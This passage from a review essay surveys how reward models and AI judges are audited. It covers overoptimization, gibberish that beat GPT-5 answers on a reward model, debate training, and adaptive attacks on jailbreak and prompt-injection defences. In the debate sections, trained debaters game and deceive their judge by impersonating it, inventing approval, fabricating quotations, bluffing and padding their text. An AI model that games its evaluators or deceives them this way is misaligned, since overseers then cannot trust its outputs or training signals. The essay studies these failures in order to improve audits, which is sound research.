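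| One by a person, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three by randomly chosen models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Three by randomly chosen models | Three by randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

RewardBench uses the design in the top row for mathematics, and it predicted almost nothing. Its human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens and its machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could score well by relying on length or layout.

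The comparison between three styles and three models is the most relevant to a static perturbation audit. Both tests have four solutions per problem, but restyling a single wrong solution predicted overoptimization much less well than collecting wrong solutions from different models. Restyled solutions probably share the same mathematical error, while an optimized policy can find many kinds of error. An audit meant to anticipate overoptimization should therefore vary the errors as well as the presentation.

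An earlier project by the same group, *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, similarly found that comparing one correct solution with many wrong ones predicted the results of optimized policies well, while RewardBench predicted them only weakly. Wen and colleagues also got better predictions from more answers per prompt, but the gain was modest. Using five answers instead of two raised the correlation from 0.64 to at most 0.68 for best-of-n and 0.69 for PPO.

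Kim and colleagues warn against choosing whichever test best matches γ. One test with an r² close to 0.9 for γ had an r² of only 0.74 for the PPO results, while another reached more than 0.83. They compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The evidence for that reading is thin, because with 14 reward models, an r² of 0.74 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.37 to 0.91, so the difference could easily be chance. The highest values in the table may also be somewhat too high, because they are the best of 16 designs tried on the same reward models.

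The researchers also tried one of the better designs on code and safety, using nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling. The design predicted results on code better than existing benchmarks did. On safety, the r² was not significant, though the rank correlation was above 0.6.

### What a good benchmark can predict

The practical case for fixed benchmarks is strong. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a full training run as the best test of a reward model, but prohibitively expensive. Even the best-of-n measurements of Kim and colleagues took more than 500,000 model runs for each reward model, while a benchmark needs only a few thousand scores.

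The best evidence in favour of benchmarks comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. Most prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing would score 25%. The researchers used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

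That is a strong result for anyone who wants to use a reward model in this way. But choosing the best of 16 is mild optimization, with a d of about 1.35, which is little more than halfway to the peak in the illustration with β = 0.2. Some benchmarks go slightly further. For example, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* collects 32 answers per prompt from each of four models, partly to test robustness to overoptimization, and best-of-32 corresponds to a d of about 1.6.

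The benchmark was less informative about reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. The match between the reward model and the policy mattered more. Results were much worse when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy or had learned from different prompts, even if its benchmark score was high. They conclude that a good score is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

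Their experiment also gives little evidence about the decline. They report the best version of each policy saved during training, under a penalty that kept it close to the starting policy. A policy that improved and then collapsed would appear in the results at its peak. The similar results for decent reward models therefore don't show that those models would hold up equally well in longer training. There is reason to doubt that they would, since the two process reward models that chose equally well among eight answers diverged in training.

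### A top-ranked reward model that preferred gibberish

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest RewardBench 2 score in Malik and colleagues' results, at 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on the part that tests whether a reward model prefers an on-topic answer to an off-topic or unresponsive one. A developer could reasonably have expected it to reject meaningless text.

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train attack policies against this model. The policies saw only the reward model's scores and could search beyond natural language. They produced repetitive fragments and words from several languages, which any reader would recognize as nonsense.

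GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts had an average reward of 17.5. Gibberish from one version of the attack averaged 33.6 and scored higher than the GPT-5 answer 97.6% of the time. Gibberish from the other version averaged 43.8 and scored higher in all 800 attempts.

Random strings of tokens averaged −3.4 and never beat the GPT-5 answer. An auditor who included such strings in a fixed test would have recorded no failures on them.

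Ordinary training might never produce such text, because developers normally penalize a model for moving away from its starting policy, and the attack did not. Developers would also notice a chatbot that had stopped producing sentences. The result is more worrying as an example of a search that ended far outside the kinds of text a benchmark covers.

### A fixed test made of known hacks

Another response is to include examples of hacking in the benchmark. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, which contains 1,203 pairs of answers, one good and one "hacked". The hacked answers follow 13 patterns, such as citing fake authorities, leaving out a necessary step of reasoning, agreeing too readily with the user or answering a slightly different question.

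About two-thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys prepared the good answers with help from language models, and GPT-5-mini created the hacked answers by rewriting each good one to add a single flaw while keeping its length and structure. Three law students then reviewed the pairs. On average, the hacked answers were 1% longer than the good ones, so a preference for length can't explain much of the result.

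Eight reward models preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs, but results on some kinds of pair were much worse. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B scored 74.2% overall but only 21.4% on pairs where appropriate caveats had been removed from the bad answer, so it usually preferred the overconfident version. Training a policy against it would clearly reward dropping caveats. Larger models were not always better, since one with 20 billion parameters scored lower overall than one with 3 billion.

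The patterns came from people and a language model, not from a policy trained against these reward models. As with Master-RM's fixed tests, a reward model that passed all 13 might still be vulnerable to another pattern that training could find.

The same limit applies to the fix that Liu, Bo and colleagues propose. It edits a reward model's final layer to make the model less sensitive to features of the hacked answers, and it raised scores on the targeted patterns by an average of 21.1 percentage points.

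Research on training monitors, which check for reward hacking and trigger a penalty or other intervention, offers similar evidence. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its success during training. Its robustness, and whether its errors lacked a pattern that the policy could learn, were better predictors.

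### Using several reward models

A committee of judges was harder to attack than a single judge, and combining reward models can make them harder to hack too. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds and used a larger gold model as the truth, as Gao and colleagues had. They compared three ways of combining the scores:

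average = mean of the five scores

worst case = lowest of the five scores

uncertainty-weighted = mean − λ × variance of the five scores

The average offers the least protection, because one badly inflated score can still raise it. An answer does well under the worst-case rule only if all five models score it highly. The uncertainty-weighted rule penalizes answers on which the models disagree.

Under best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization with the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted rule, even when 25% of the training labels were wrong. Averaging did overoptimize with those noisy labels. Under PPO, both cautious rules reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

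These results are encouraging for ordinary training, but the protection depends on disagreement among the models. All five had the same pretrained base and training data, so they could share errors that none of the three rules would detect.

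## Debaters trained by reinforcement learning against a fixed judge

Unlike an ensemble of reward models, debate offers protection by adding an opponent that reads each answer and earns reward by convincing the judge that the answer is wrong. The opponent may notice errors that the judge would miss, but it may also learn to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper from August 2026, found evidence of both. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model's verdicts supply the reward.

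### The game and its rewards

The tasks were mathematics problems similar to those on the AIME. The researchers had the correct answers but kept them out of debate training and used them only to measure its results, because debate is supposed to work on tasks where nobody has the answers.

In each debate, a player called Alice writes a solution to the problem, a critic called Bob responds to it, and the judge decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. One policy, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, plays both roles and learns from both. Each player can reason privately before writing the text that the judge sees.

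The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, is a smaller model that stayed fixed throughout training. It solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of training the judge was assessing a stronger model.

The judge votes eight times on each debate, and the votes determine both rewards:

Alice's reward: r = votes for Alice ÷ 8

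Bob's reward: 1 − r

If Alice gets six of the eight votes, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. Bob therefore gains from any rejection, even when Alice is right. To account for this, the prompt tells the judge to ignore persuasive language and scrutinize the critique.

The researchers compared debate with a baseline in which Alice has no opponent and the judge votes on her solution alone. They also trained a policy on the correct answers, which gave an approximate upper limit.

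### Measuring the judge while training runs

The researchers tracked the judge's quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well yes-or-no predictions match the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong solutions it rejects, FP the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and FN the number of correct solutions it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

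A hypothetical example shows why this is more useful than accuracy. Alice submits 1,000 solutions before she learns to fool the judge and another 1,000 afterward, and 700 are correct each time.

| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Alice's average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 650 of 700 | 100 of 300 | 0.75 | 85% | 0.63 |
| After | 690 of 700 | 270 of 300 | 0.96 | 72% | 0.20 |

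Alice's reward has risen although her mathematics is no better. The judge's accuracy is 72%, only two points above the 70% it would reach by accepting everything. The MCC shows the loss much more clearly than accuracy does. The study defines reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC during training.

### Training with and without a critic

When Alice trained alone, her reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell. Her accuracy improved at first, then declined. She had learned to impersonate the judge or Bob in comments she added to her solutions. These comments appeared in about 90% of her outputs by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. In one late solution, to a problem about the order in which a secretary types letters, Alice reached a wrong total and added made-up approval from both Bob and the judge, and the real judge accepted the answer.

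Alice also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. The judge checked Alice's work less and less thoroughly. Its written responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, even though its weights had not changed.

With Bob in the game, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. She still took shortcuts, but the impersonation did not become established. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped or claims she had not justified, which convinced the judge. His complaints about ambiguous wording in the problems sometimes won him a few votes but rarely a majority.

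Alice's peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% when she trained on the correct answers. The critic therefore recovered this share of the gap between the judge's reward and a perfect one:

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 = 45%

The percentage is a rough estimate. Given the paper's margins of error, the gain of 2.1 points could be anywhere from 0.7 to 3.5, and the share of the gap anywhere from about 17% to 74%. Even those ranges are too narrow, because the calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent. The upper limit also comes from a single training run.

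The researchers consider lasting accuracy more important than a higher peak. On a task without known answers, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so a method that stays at its peak accuracy is safer than one whose training has to be stopped at the right moment.

Some of that stability may come from slower learning. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. The paper does not report a baseline at the lower rate, so it is unclear how much of the delay before Alice began to hack the judge came from slower learning. Slower learning probably doesn't explain the whole result, since Alice reached a higher peak with a critic than without one.

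Two simpler changes to the baseline did not help. One showed the judge two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred. Comparisons had resisted Raina and colleagues' learned phrases better than single scores had, but Alice hacked the comparisons faster. This preliminary experiment suggests that the advantage does not carry over to an opponent that rewrites whole answers. The other change made Alice divide her solution into short numbered steps. Her accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster.

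### When the critic attacks the judge

In preliminary runs, Bob's critiques had no length limit. They grew much longer, and he soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Alice's accuracy collapsed, according to the team's blog post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

The researchers responded by limiting the number of words in critiques and penalizing Bob for exceeding the limit. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented the collapse, and Alice reached similar peak accuracy under each. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, though Alice's accuracy did not fall.

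A word limit also restricts honest criticism. In one debate, Bob needed fewer than 100 words to explain that Alice's supposed minimum was impossible because the equation behind it lacked the three positive roots she needed. Other errors may take longer to explain, and the judge will miss them if the critic cannot explain them within the limit. The researchers think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training with current models, unless some rule restrains the players.

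Even with the limits, Bob often used bold type and capital letters and insisted that Alice had made a catastrophic mistake. The team does not regard a dishonest Bob as a failure in itself. After training, a developer would keep only Alice's first answer and discard Bob, so he can argue his case whatever the facts, like a defence attorney. This is reasonable as long as his exaggerations don't obscure the difference between right and wrong solutions. The team finds it hard to be confident about his behaviour.

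Bob's instructions had little lasting effect. The default prompt called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. A prompt that told him to make the strongest case against Alice led to the same behaviour. An auditor who tested the judge on debates from before training would therefore have tested it against a critic that behaved differently. At that stage, an objection from Bob was some evidence of an error, but once he objected to nearly everything, the judge could learn only from the content of his objections.

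The critic did more damage to a weaker judge. The researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. Bob now relied mainly on bluffing. He routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed she had misread the problem, and he easily swayed the judge.

Letting Alice reply to the critique raised her accuracy almost to the level she reached with the normal judge and no reply. Her replies, like the critique, used capitals and accusations, but the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics. With the normal judge, the extra turn did not improve accuracy.

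The weakened judge with the extra turn started with a lower MCC than the normal judge without it, but the two declined at about the same rate. The researchers suggest that the rate of decline matters more than the starting level for keeping Alice accurate. If so, a fixed test run before training misses the more important factor, because it measures only the starting level.

### Which exploits an audit would have listed

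The paper does not report a bias audit of the judge before training, but we can still compare what the players learned with the edits in suites such as CALM. The last column of the table is a judgement based on those edits, not a test result.

| What the trained player did | Player | Would a presentation audit include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at great length | Bob | Yes, as padding |
| Used bold type, capitals and emphatic language | Both | Yes, as layout or tone |
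| Wrote with authority | Alice | Probably, as tone |
| Impersonated the judge or the critic | Alice | Probably not |
| Invented quotations from the other player | Bob | Probably not |
| Objected to ambiguous wording | Bob | No |
| Took unjustified mathematical shortcuts | Alice | No |

Bias suites routinely test for length and emphasis, so an audit could well have revealed these biases. But the auditor would have needed to pad the critiques as well as the solutions, because the damaging length bias here concerned the critiques, and most suites edit the answer being evaluated. Even then, padding an ordinary critique might have changed only a few percent of verdicts, whereas the trained critic won nearly all of them.

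A list of changes to tone and layout would not include impersonation, but a good set of prompt injections, such as RobustJudge's, would include something like it. Alice found her version without anyone designing it.

The invented quotations are harder to anticipate, because a presentation audit keeps the content of an argument the same. Bob changed the content by lying about what Alice had written, and a judge could ignore every change of layout and still accept the false quotations. CALM's fake citations are the closest standard edit, but they refer to an outside source that the judge cannot look up. Here the judge could have checked the quotation against Alice's solution, which it had in front of it, but did not.

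An audit of presentation would also have missed the opposite problem, a judge that resists good arguments. The researchers trained Bob separately with access to the correct answers. He learned to classify Alice's solutions reasonably well when they rewarded him for doing so himself, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too stubborn or its votes too noisy. Either problem would limit what honest criticism can achieve, even if changes in wording never affected the judge's verdicts.

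A trick that works on one question probably works on many others. Alice's reward on held-out problems stayed closer to her training reward under an AI judge than under the answer checker. The researchers suggest this is because a judge's errors recur from problem to problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. A few exploitable training questions might therefore do widespread damage. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper, likewise shows that a few judging errors can lead to a large error in what the model learns.

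### Accuracy can improve while the judge gets worse

Google DeepMind's paper compares its results with a concurrent project that also trained debaters on mathematics by reinforcement learning against a weaker judge. In that project, the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious critiques, and this hacking got worse during training.

The other project used easier problems, most of which its policy could solve from the start, and limited the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens. Google DeepMind's researchers think the limit was needed because the policy had so little left to learn. Their own policy had room to improve as both a solver and a critic. It is uncertain whether this difference explains why only the other project's critic ran out of control, especially since Google DeepMind's critic did the same before the researchers limited the length of its output.

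A policy can improve even while its judge gets worse. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and these rates fall to 30% and 10% after the critic has trained. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution still receives three times the reward of a wrong one on average. The policy can learn from that difference, although the signal is weaker.

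Google DeepMind found something similar in experiments with deliberately misleading players. The researchers told Bob to steer the weakened judge towards the wrong verdict, and he kept inventing errors throughout training. The judge's quality suffered, but Alice's accuracy still peaked at roughly the usual level. Her accuracy also recovered when the researchers told her to give wrong answers, because solving the problem was an easier way to win.

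A hacked judge therefore does not always mean that training failed for a developer who will use only Alice's answers. Hacking is more serious if the verdict matters, for example when a debate decides whether to approve an AI system's action. The developer of a system for unverifiable tasks would not know whether training had failed, because measuring accuracy or MCC requires knowing the correct answers.

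### Selecting arguments without training debaters

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so a less demanding way to test a debate would be valuable. The research group Arcadia Alignment tried best-of-n sampling in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker open model judged every combination. This let the researchers calculate how the results would change if either player chose the best of several attempts.

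For a pool of N solutions ranked from worst to best by the judge, best-of-n sampling selects the one at rank k with probability

(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above k, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. In a pool of 50, best-of-10 selects the candidate the judge ranks highest about 18% of the time. The critic is instead more likely to select the critiques that lower the judge's score most. Each solution's score is its average over the critiques the critic selects.

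On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, selecting solutions without a critic raised the judge's scores but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, and it also helped on formal proofs. On visual puzzles, selection improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic. A further reply from the solver increased accuracy on programming and puzzles but reduced it on proofs.

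Choosing the strongest critique instead of a random one made almost no difference. This seems to conflict with preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, in which training a debater against a frozen critic was no better than training it without one. Google DeepMind concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the debater.

The results may differ because reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-n sampling, lets Alice reuse a successful trick on later questions. This gives her time to find one that a frozen critic never answers. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method cannot study such universal tricks. Its main experiments also covered only 28 questions, too few to detect a small benefit from stronger critiques.

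The method is useful for rejecting a debate format, since a judge that fails under best-of-10 is unlikely to hold up against trained debaters. Passing is weaker evidence that the judge will hold up. The method can also be expensive. With replies included, each question took about 52,500 calls to the debating model and cost roughly $500.

### Predicting whether a critic will help

Another kind of fixed test measures whether a judge can make good use of a critic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In each pair, a stronger model wrote the solutions and critiques, and a weaker one judged them. Unlike Bob, the critic could agree with a solution and still win.

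In three pairs, debate raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to correct and wrong solutions, by 7 to 16 points over a format in which the solver defended its answer alone. Most of the gain came from a drop of 7 to 10 percentage points in the share of wrong answers the judge accepted. It rejected about as many correct answers in both formats.

In the other two pairs, debate had no measurable effect. The critics were no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Once the judges had a critique to read, they checked solutions much less often and summarized the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

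Elasky and colleagues therefore propose a "predeployment audit" that checks whether the critic is a better classifier than the judge and whether the judge will verify the critic's claims. This audit is more relevant to debate than a test of layout or tone, and its second check might have exposed the weakened judge that believed invented quotations. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), an updated account by the same researchers, adds mathematics and describes the condition as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

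The proposal rests on five pairs, each of which met both conditions or neither, so the data cannot show whether one condition matters more. None of the evidence comes from training, which could change whether either condition is met. A critic that learns to object to everything is no longer a useful classifier, even if it can still tell right answers from wrong ones. The judge's checking can change too. Google DeepMind's frozen judge became more superficial because Alice wrote different text, so a test at the start would have made its checking look better than it later was.

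Judges also differ widely in how they respond to the same debates. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about science and technology. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that change was not statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The contrast with human judges is less clear than the paper's title suggests. The human participants started at 41.3%, partly because the researchers had recruited similar numbers of people with true and false beliefs about each topic, so they had much more room to improve than a model that started at 85%. Some AI judges also improved when the researchers gave them true or false beliefs through their prompts. GPT-4o rose from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%, although the human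 gain of 16 points was larger than either. Claude Sonnet 4 still did not improve.

None of these debaters had trained against their judges, so the human result is no evidence that people would withstand a critic trained against them. People would also be far too slow to judge the debates in a full training run.

### A judge checked and repaired before training

These studies show what debaters learn to exploit in a judge, but none of them first audited the judge for bias and then checked whether training led debaters to exploit the weaknesses the audit had found. They therefore don't show whether an audit would have predicted what the debaters exploited.

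In the closest case, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) checked GPT-4 Turbo before using it as a judge in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. The debates were over questions about short stories. The debaters could read the stories, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. The researchers found that the judge was overconfident. They also found that when only one debater argued, the judge agreed 72% of the time, although that debater had the correct answer in only half the cases.

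The researchers fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts from earlier debates, which made it more accurate and better calibrated. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to win debates, using a form of direct preference optimization. Their version generates pairs of speeches for the same side and makes the model more likely to produce the speech that leaves the judge more confident in that side.

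Arnesen and colleagues found that training a model to debate a copy of itself improved the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. They found no such improvement when they trained a model to persuade the judge without an opponent. The debate result is encouraging, but the optimization was probably milder than in the 2026 experiments, because the training method penalizes a model for moving far from its starting point and the debates had only two turns.

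The repair also removed the weaknesses the check had found, so the successful training run cannot show how serious they were. Only a comparison with debaters trained against the original GPT-4 Turbo could show whether the 72% figure predicted what they would learn to exploit.

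## What an adaptive audit has to include

Image recognition researchers were testing models against optimized adversaries long before language models were used as judges. They use adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a classifier gives the wrong label. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) note in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* that only a handful of the hundreds of proposed defences have held up. Most of the others looked strong because their developers had attacked them poorly. People auditing an AI judge can make the same mistakes.

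### Signs that an attack was too weak

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018. Seven worked by making the classifier's gradients missing, random or misleading, which stopped gradient search but left the classifier's errors in place. Attacks designed to work around the unusable gradients defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

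Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how that defence works. The order matters because an older attack was tuned on other systems, so if it fails on a new defence, it may only need adjusting.

The results of an attack often show that it was too weak:

| Result in an image test | Why it is suspicious |
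|---|---|
| One gradient step beats a longer search | The longer search should improve on that step |
| An attacker without the weights beats one who has them | The attacker with the weights could ignore them |
| Random sampling finds errors that gradient search misses | Gradients should be a better guide than chance |
| Permitting larger changes does not raise success | The small changes are still permitted |
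| An attack with no limit on changes sometimes fails | It could replace the image with one of another object |

A defence called thermometer encoding shows how such a sign can be overlooked. Its developers reported 80% accuracy under their own white-box attack, but images prepared on a different model lowered accuracy to 67%. The weaker attack had done better, so the white-box attack could not have been working properly. Athalye and colleagues designed a white-box attack for this defence that lowered accuracy to 30%.

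Some searches on judges have shown similar signs of weakness, including the gradient search on Qwen-7B and the white-box searches in RobustJudge.

By 2020, nearly all new image defences came with an adaptive evaluation. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still circumvented all thirteen of the defences they chose from leading conferences. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than the developers', but no single strategy worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. An audit therefore needs people who study the particular judge as well as software that searches for its errors.

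### Defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied adaptive attacks to 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Four of the 12 were filters that classify text as safe or unsafe, which is close to what a judge does. Automated search beat three of these filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

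Over 500 people also took part in a red-teaming competition. On a selected subset of the tests, they collectively succeeded every time, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The search therefore missed attacks that people could find. But because this compares a crowd with a program, it doesn't show that a typical person is the better attacker.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive tests in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. For each defence, they recorded the success rates of the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive attack. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average across defences was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks.

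Fixed tests therefore gave some indication of how much damage an adversary could do. Taking the worst of several fixed attacks probably helped, as it did in Maloyan's experiments. The true gap may be smaller, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, chosen because the undefended model was already vulnerable to them. But a good fixed result didn't reliably show that a particular defence would hold up. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defences that did best against fixed attacks.

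Newer models show the same pattern. In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) added the filter Llama Guard 3 to DeepSeek V4 Flash. The filter lowered the success rate of plain harmful requests from 25.9% to 2.8%. It lowered the success rate of X-Teaming, an attack that revises its prompts based on the model's replies, only from 50% to 39.9%.

### Who the attacker is and what it knows

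An audit of a judge should start by stating what the attacker wants, what it may write and what it can see. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls this a threat model. Without one, nobody can tell which experiment would refute a claim of robustness. For a judge, the attacker's goal might be to get a wrong answer accepted. The attacker might have access to the judge's weights, its probabilities or only its verdicts, and good results against an attacker with little access don't show what one with more could do. Google DeepMind's debaters, for example, received the share of eight votes as their reward, which is more informative than a single verdict.

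The attacker should also know about every mitigation, including filters, word limits and instructions to ignore persuasive language. Zimmermann and colleagues describe a defence that added a detector for altered images. Its developers reported 99% accuracy under attack, but their attack ignored the detector. An attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector lowered accuracy to below 12%. Knowing the mechanism made less difference for one defence that Nasr and colleagues tested, where a search attack succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it.

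Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep something secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Choosing the order of the two answers at random for each debate would qualify. A private judging prompt is less reliable, because the null model tuned on paraphrases of AlpacaEval's prompt still did almost as well on the real one.

Over a long reinforcement learning run, a debater can learn to evade a judge's protection without being told how it works, because training rewards whatever gets past it. An audit can therefore reasonably assume that the debater knows how the judge is protected.

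### Several searches and a curve for each

The best search method differs from one model to another. Le and colleagues ran two adaptive attacks on undefended models. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 98% of the time and X-Teaming 50%. X-Teaming did better on Kimi K3, succeeding 28.1% of the time compared with 19.4% for AutoDAN-Turbo. An auditor who chose one method from the DeepSeek results would have used the weaker one on Kimi K3.

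An audit should combine attack methods that can fail for different reasons, because two variants of the same search add little. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend reinforcement learning, search over whole texts and human red-teaming instead.

The audit should then report the worst result for each item:

worst-case success = items on which at least one method succeeds ÷ items tested

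If two methods each fool the judge on 30% of questions, an adversary who can try both will succeed on between 30% and 60% of them, depending on how many questions the methods have in common. An auditor who reports only the better method's average would report 30% regardless of the overlap.

An attack's success also depends on its budget, so the audit needs to plot each method's success across a range of budgets. For image recognition, Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting success against the size of the permitted change and, separately, against the number of search steps. The amount of search is the more useful scale for a judge, because no simple measure of distance captures how much an argument has changed. Carlini and colleagues also suggest doubling the number of steps to check whether the search had finished. If success rises, it had not, and the earlier figure understated the judge's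 vulnerability.

Athalye and colleagues argue against artificially limiting an attacker's computing power, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. This is a good rule for security, where an attacker can keep trying. But a debater's training run ends, and a curve showing results at different compute budgets lets a developer look up the result for the budget that matters.

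### Labels, ordinary accuracy and later changes

An adaptive audit has to establish which answers are right without relying on the judge. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand because an attack can also fool the model that scores it. To audit a judge, the auditor can use problems with verifiable answers or ask people who have not seen the judge's verdict to assess the answers.

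Using the judge's original verdict as the reference can also hide failures. Zimmermann and colleagues found this error in the evaluation of an image defence. The attack pushed the classifier away from its own prediction even when that prediction was wrong, so it sometimes corrected the mistake and made the classifier look more accurate under attack. When the attack pushed the classifier away from the true label instead, accuracy fell drastically.

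The audit must also report accuracy on ordinary inputs, because a defence can block attacks and still make a system less useful. Le and colleagues found that DRIFT, a defence that restricts how an AI agent uses tools, cut the success rate of prompt injections on one benchmark from 33% to 2%. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 73% to 28%. If a judge may abstain, the audit should show how many sound answers the judge declines to assess at each level of caution.

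Finally, a change to the judge calls for a new audit. If a developer repairs a weakness and reruns the same attack, that attack is now a fixed test, because it was designed for the previous version. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to test data, which developers should not use to tune a model.

A new model counts as a change too, even if it is more capable. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a set of adaptive attacks that Google DeepMind runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. They found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, as Zheng and colleagues had suspected of GPT-4.

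### Planting a flaw for the search to find

When an attack finds nothing, either the judge is robust or the attack is weak. Zimmermann and colleagues devised a control that can expose a weak attack. They modify the defended model so that it is certain to contain an error, run the original attack on it and check whether the attack finds the error.

For each test image, Zimmermann and colleagues generate two sets of altered copies, one well inside the permitted range of changes and one at its edge. They then retrain only the classifier's last layer to separate the two sets. The original image belongs with the first set, so every image at the edge is now an adversarial example. A sound attack should find one for nearly every test image, and they set the pass mark at 95%.

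They applied the control to the published evaluations of thirteen defences, and eleven of the evaluations failed. In one of them, the attack found an error only 4% of the time, although every image had one. The evaluation code had let part of the model change during the attack. After they corrected this and raised the number of search steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the control every time. The defence's accuracy under attack then fell from a reported 60% to 1% or less.

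The planted flaw must be neither too easy nor too hard to find. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with a hard version and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds. If the attack can't reach that success rate on any version, it fails the test. The auditor then tries random sampling with a similar number of attempts. In one of the two weak evaluations that passed, random sampling found the flaw more than 75% of the time, so passing was little evidence of a strong attack.

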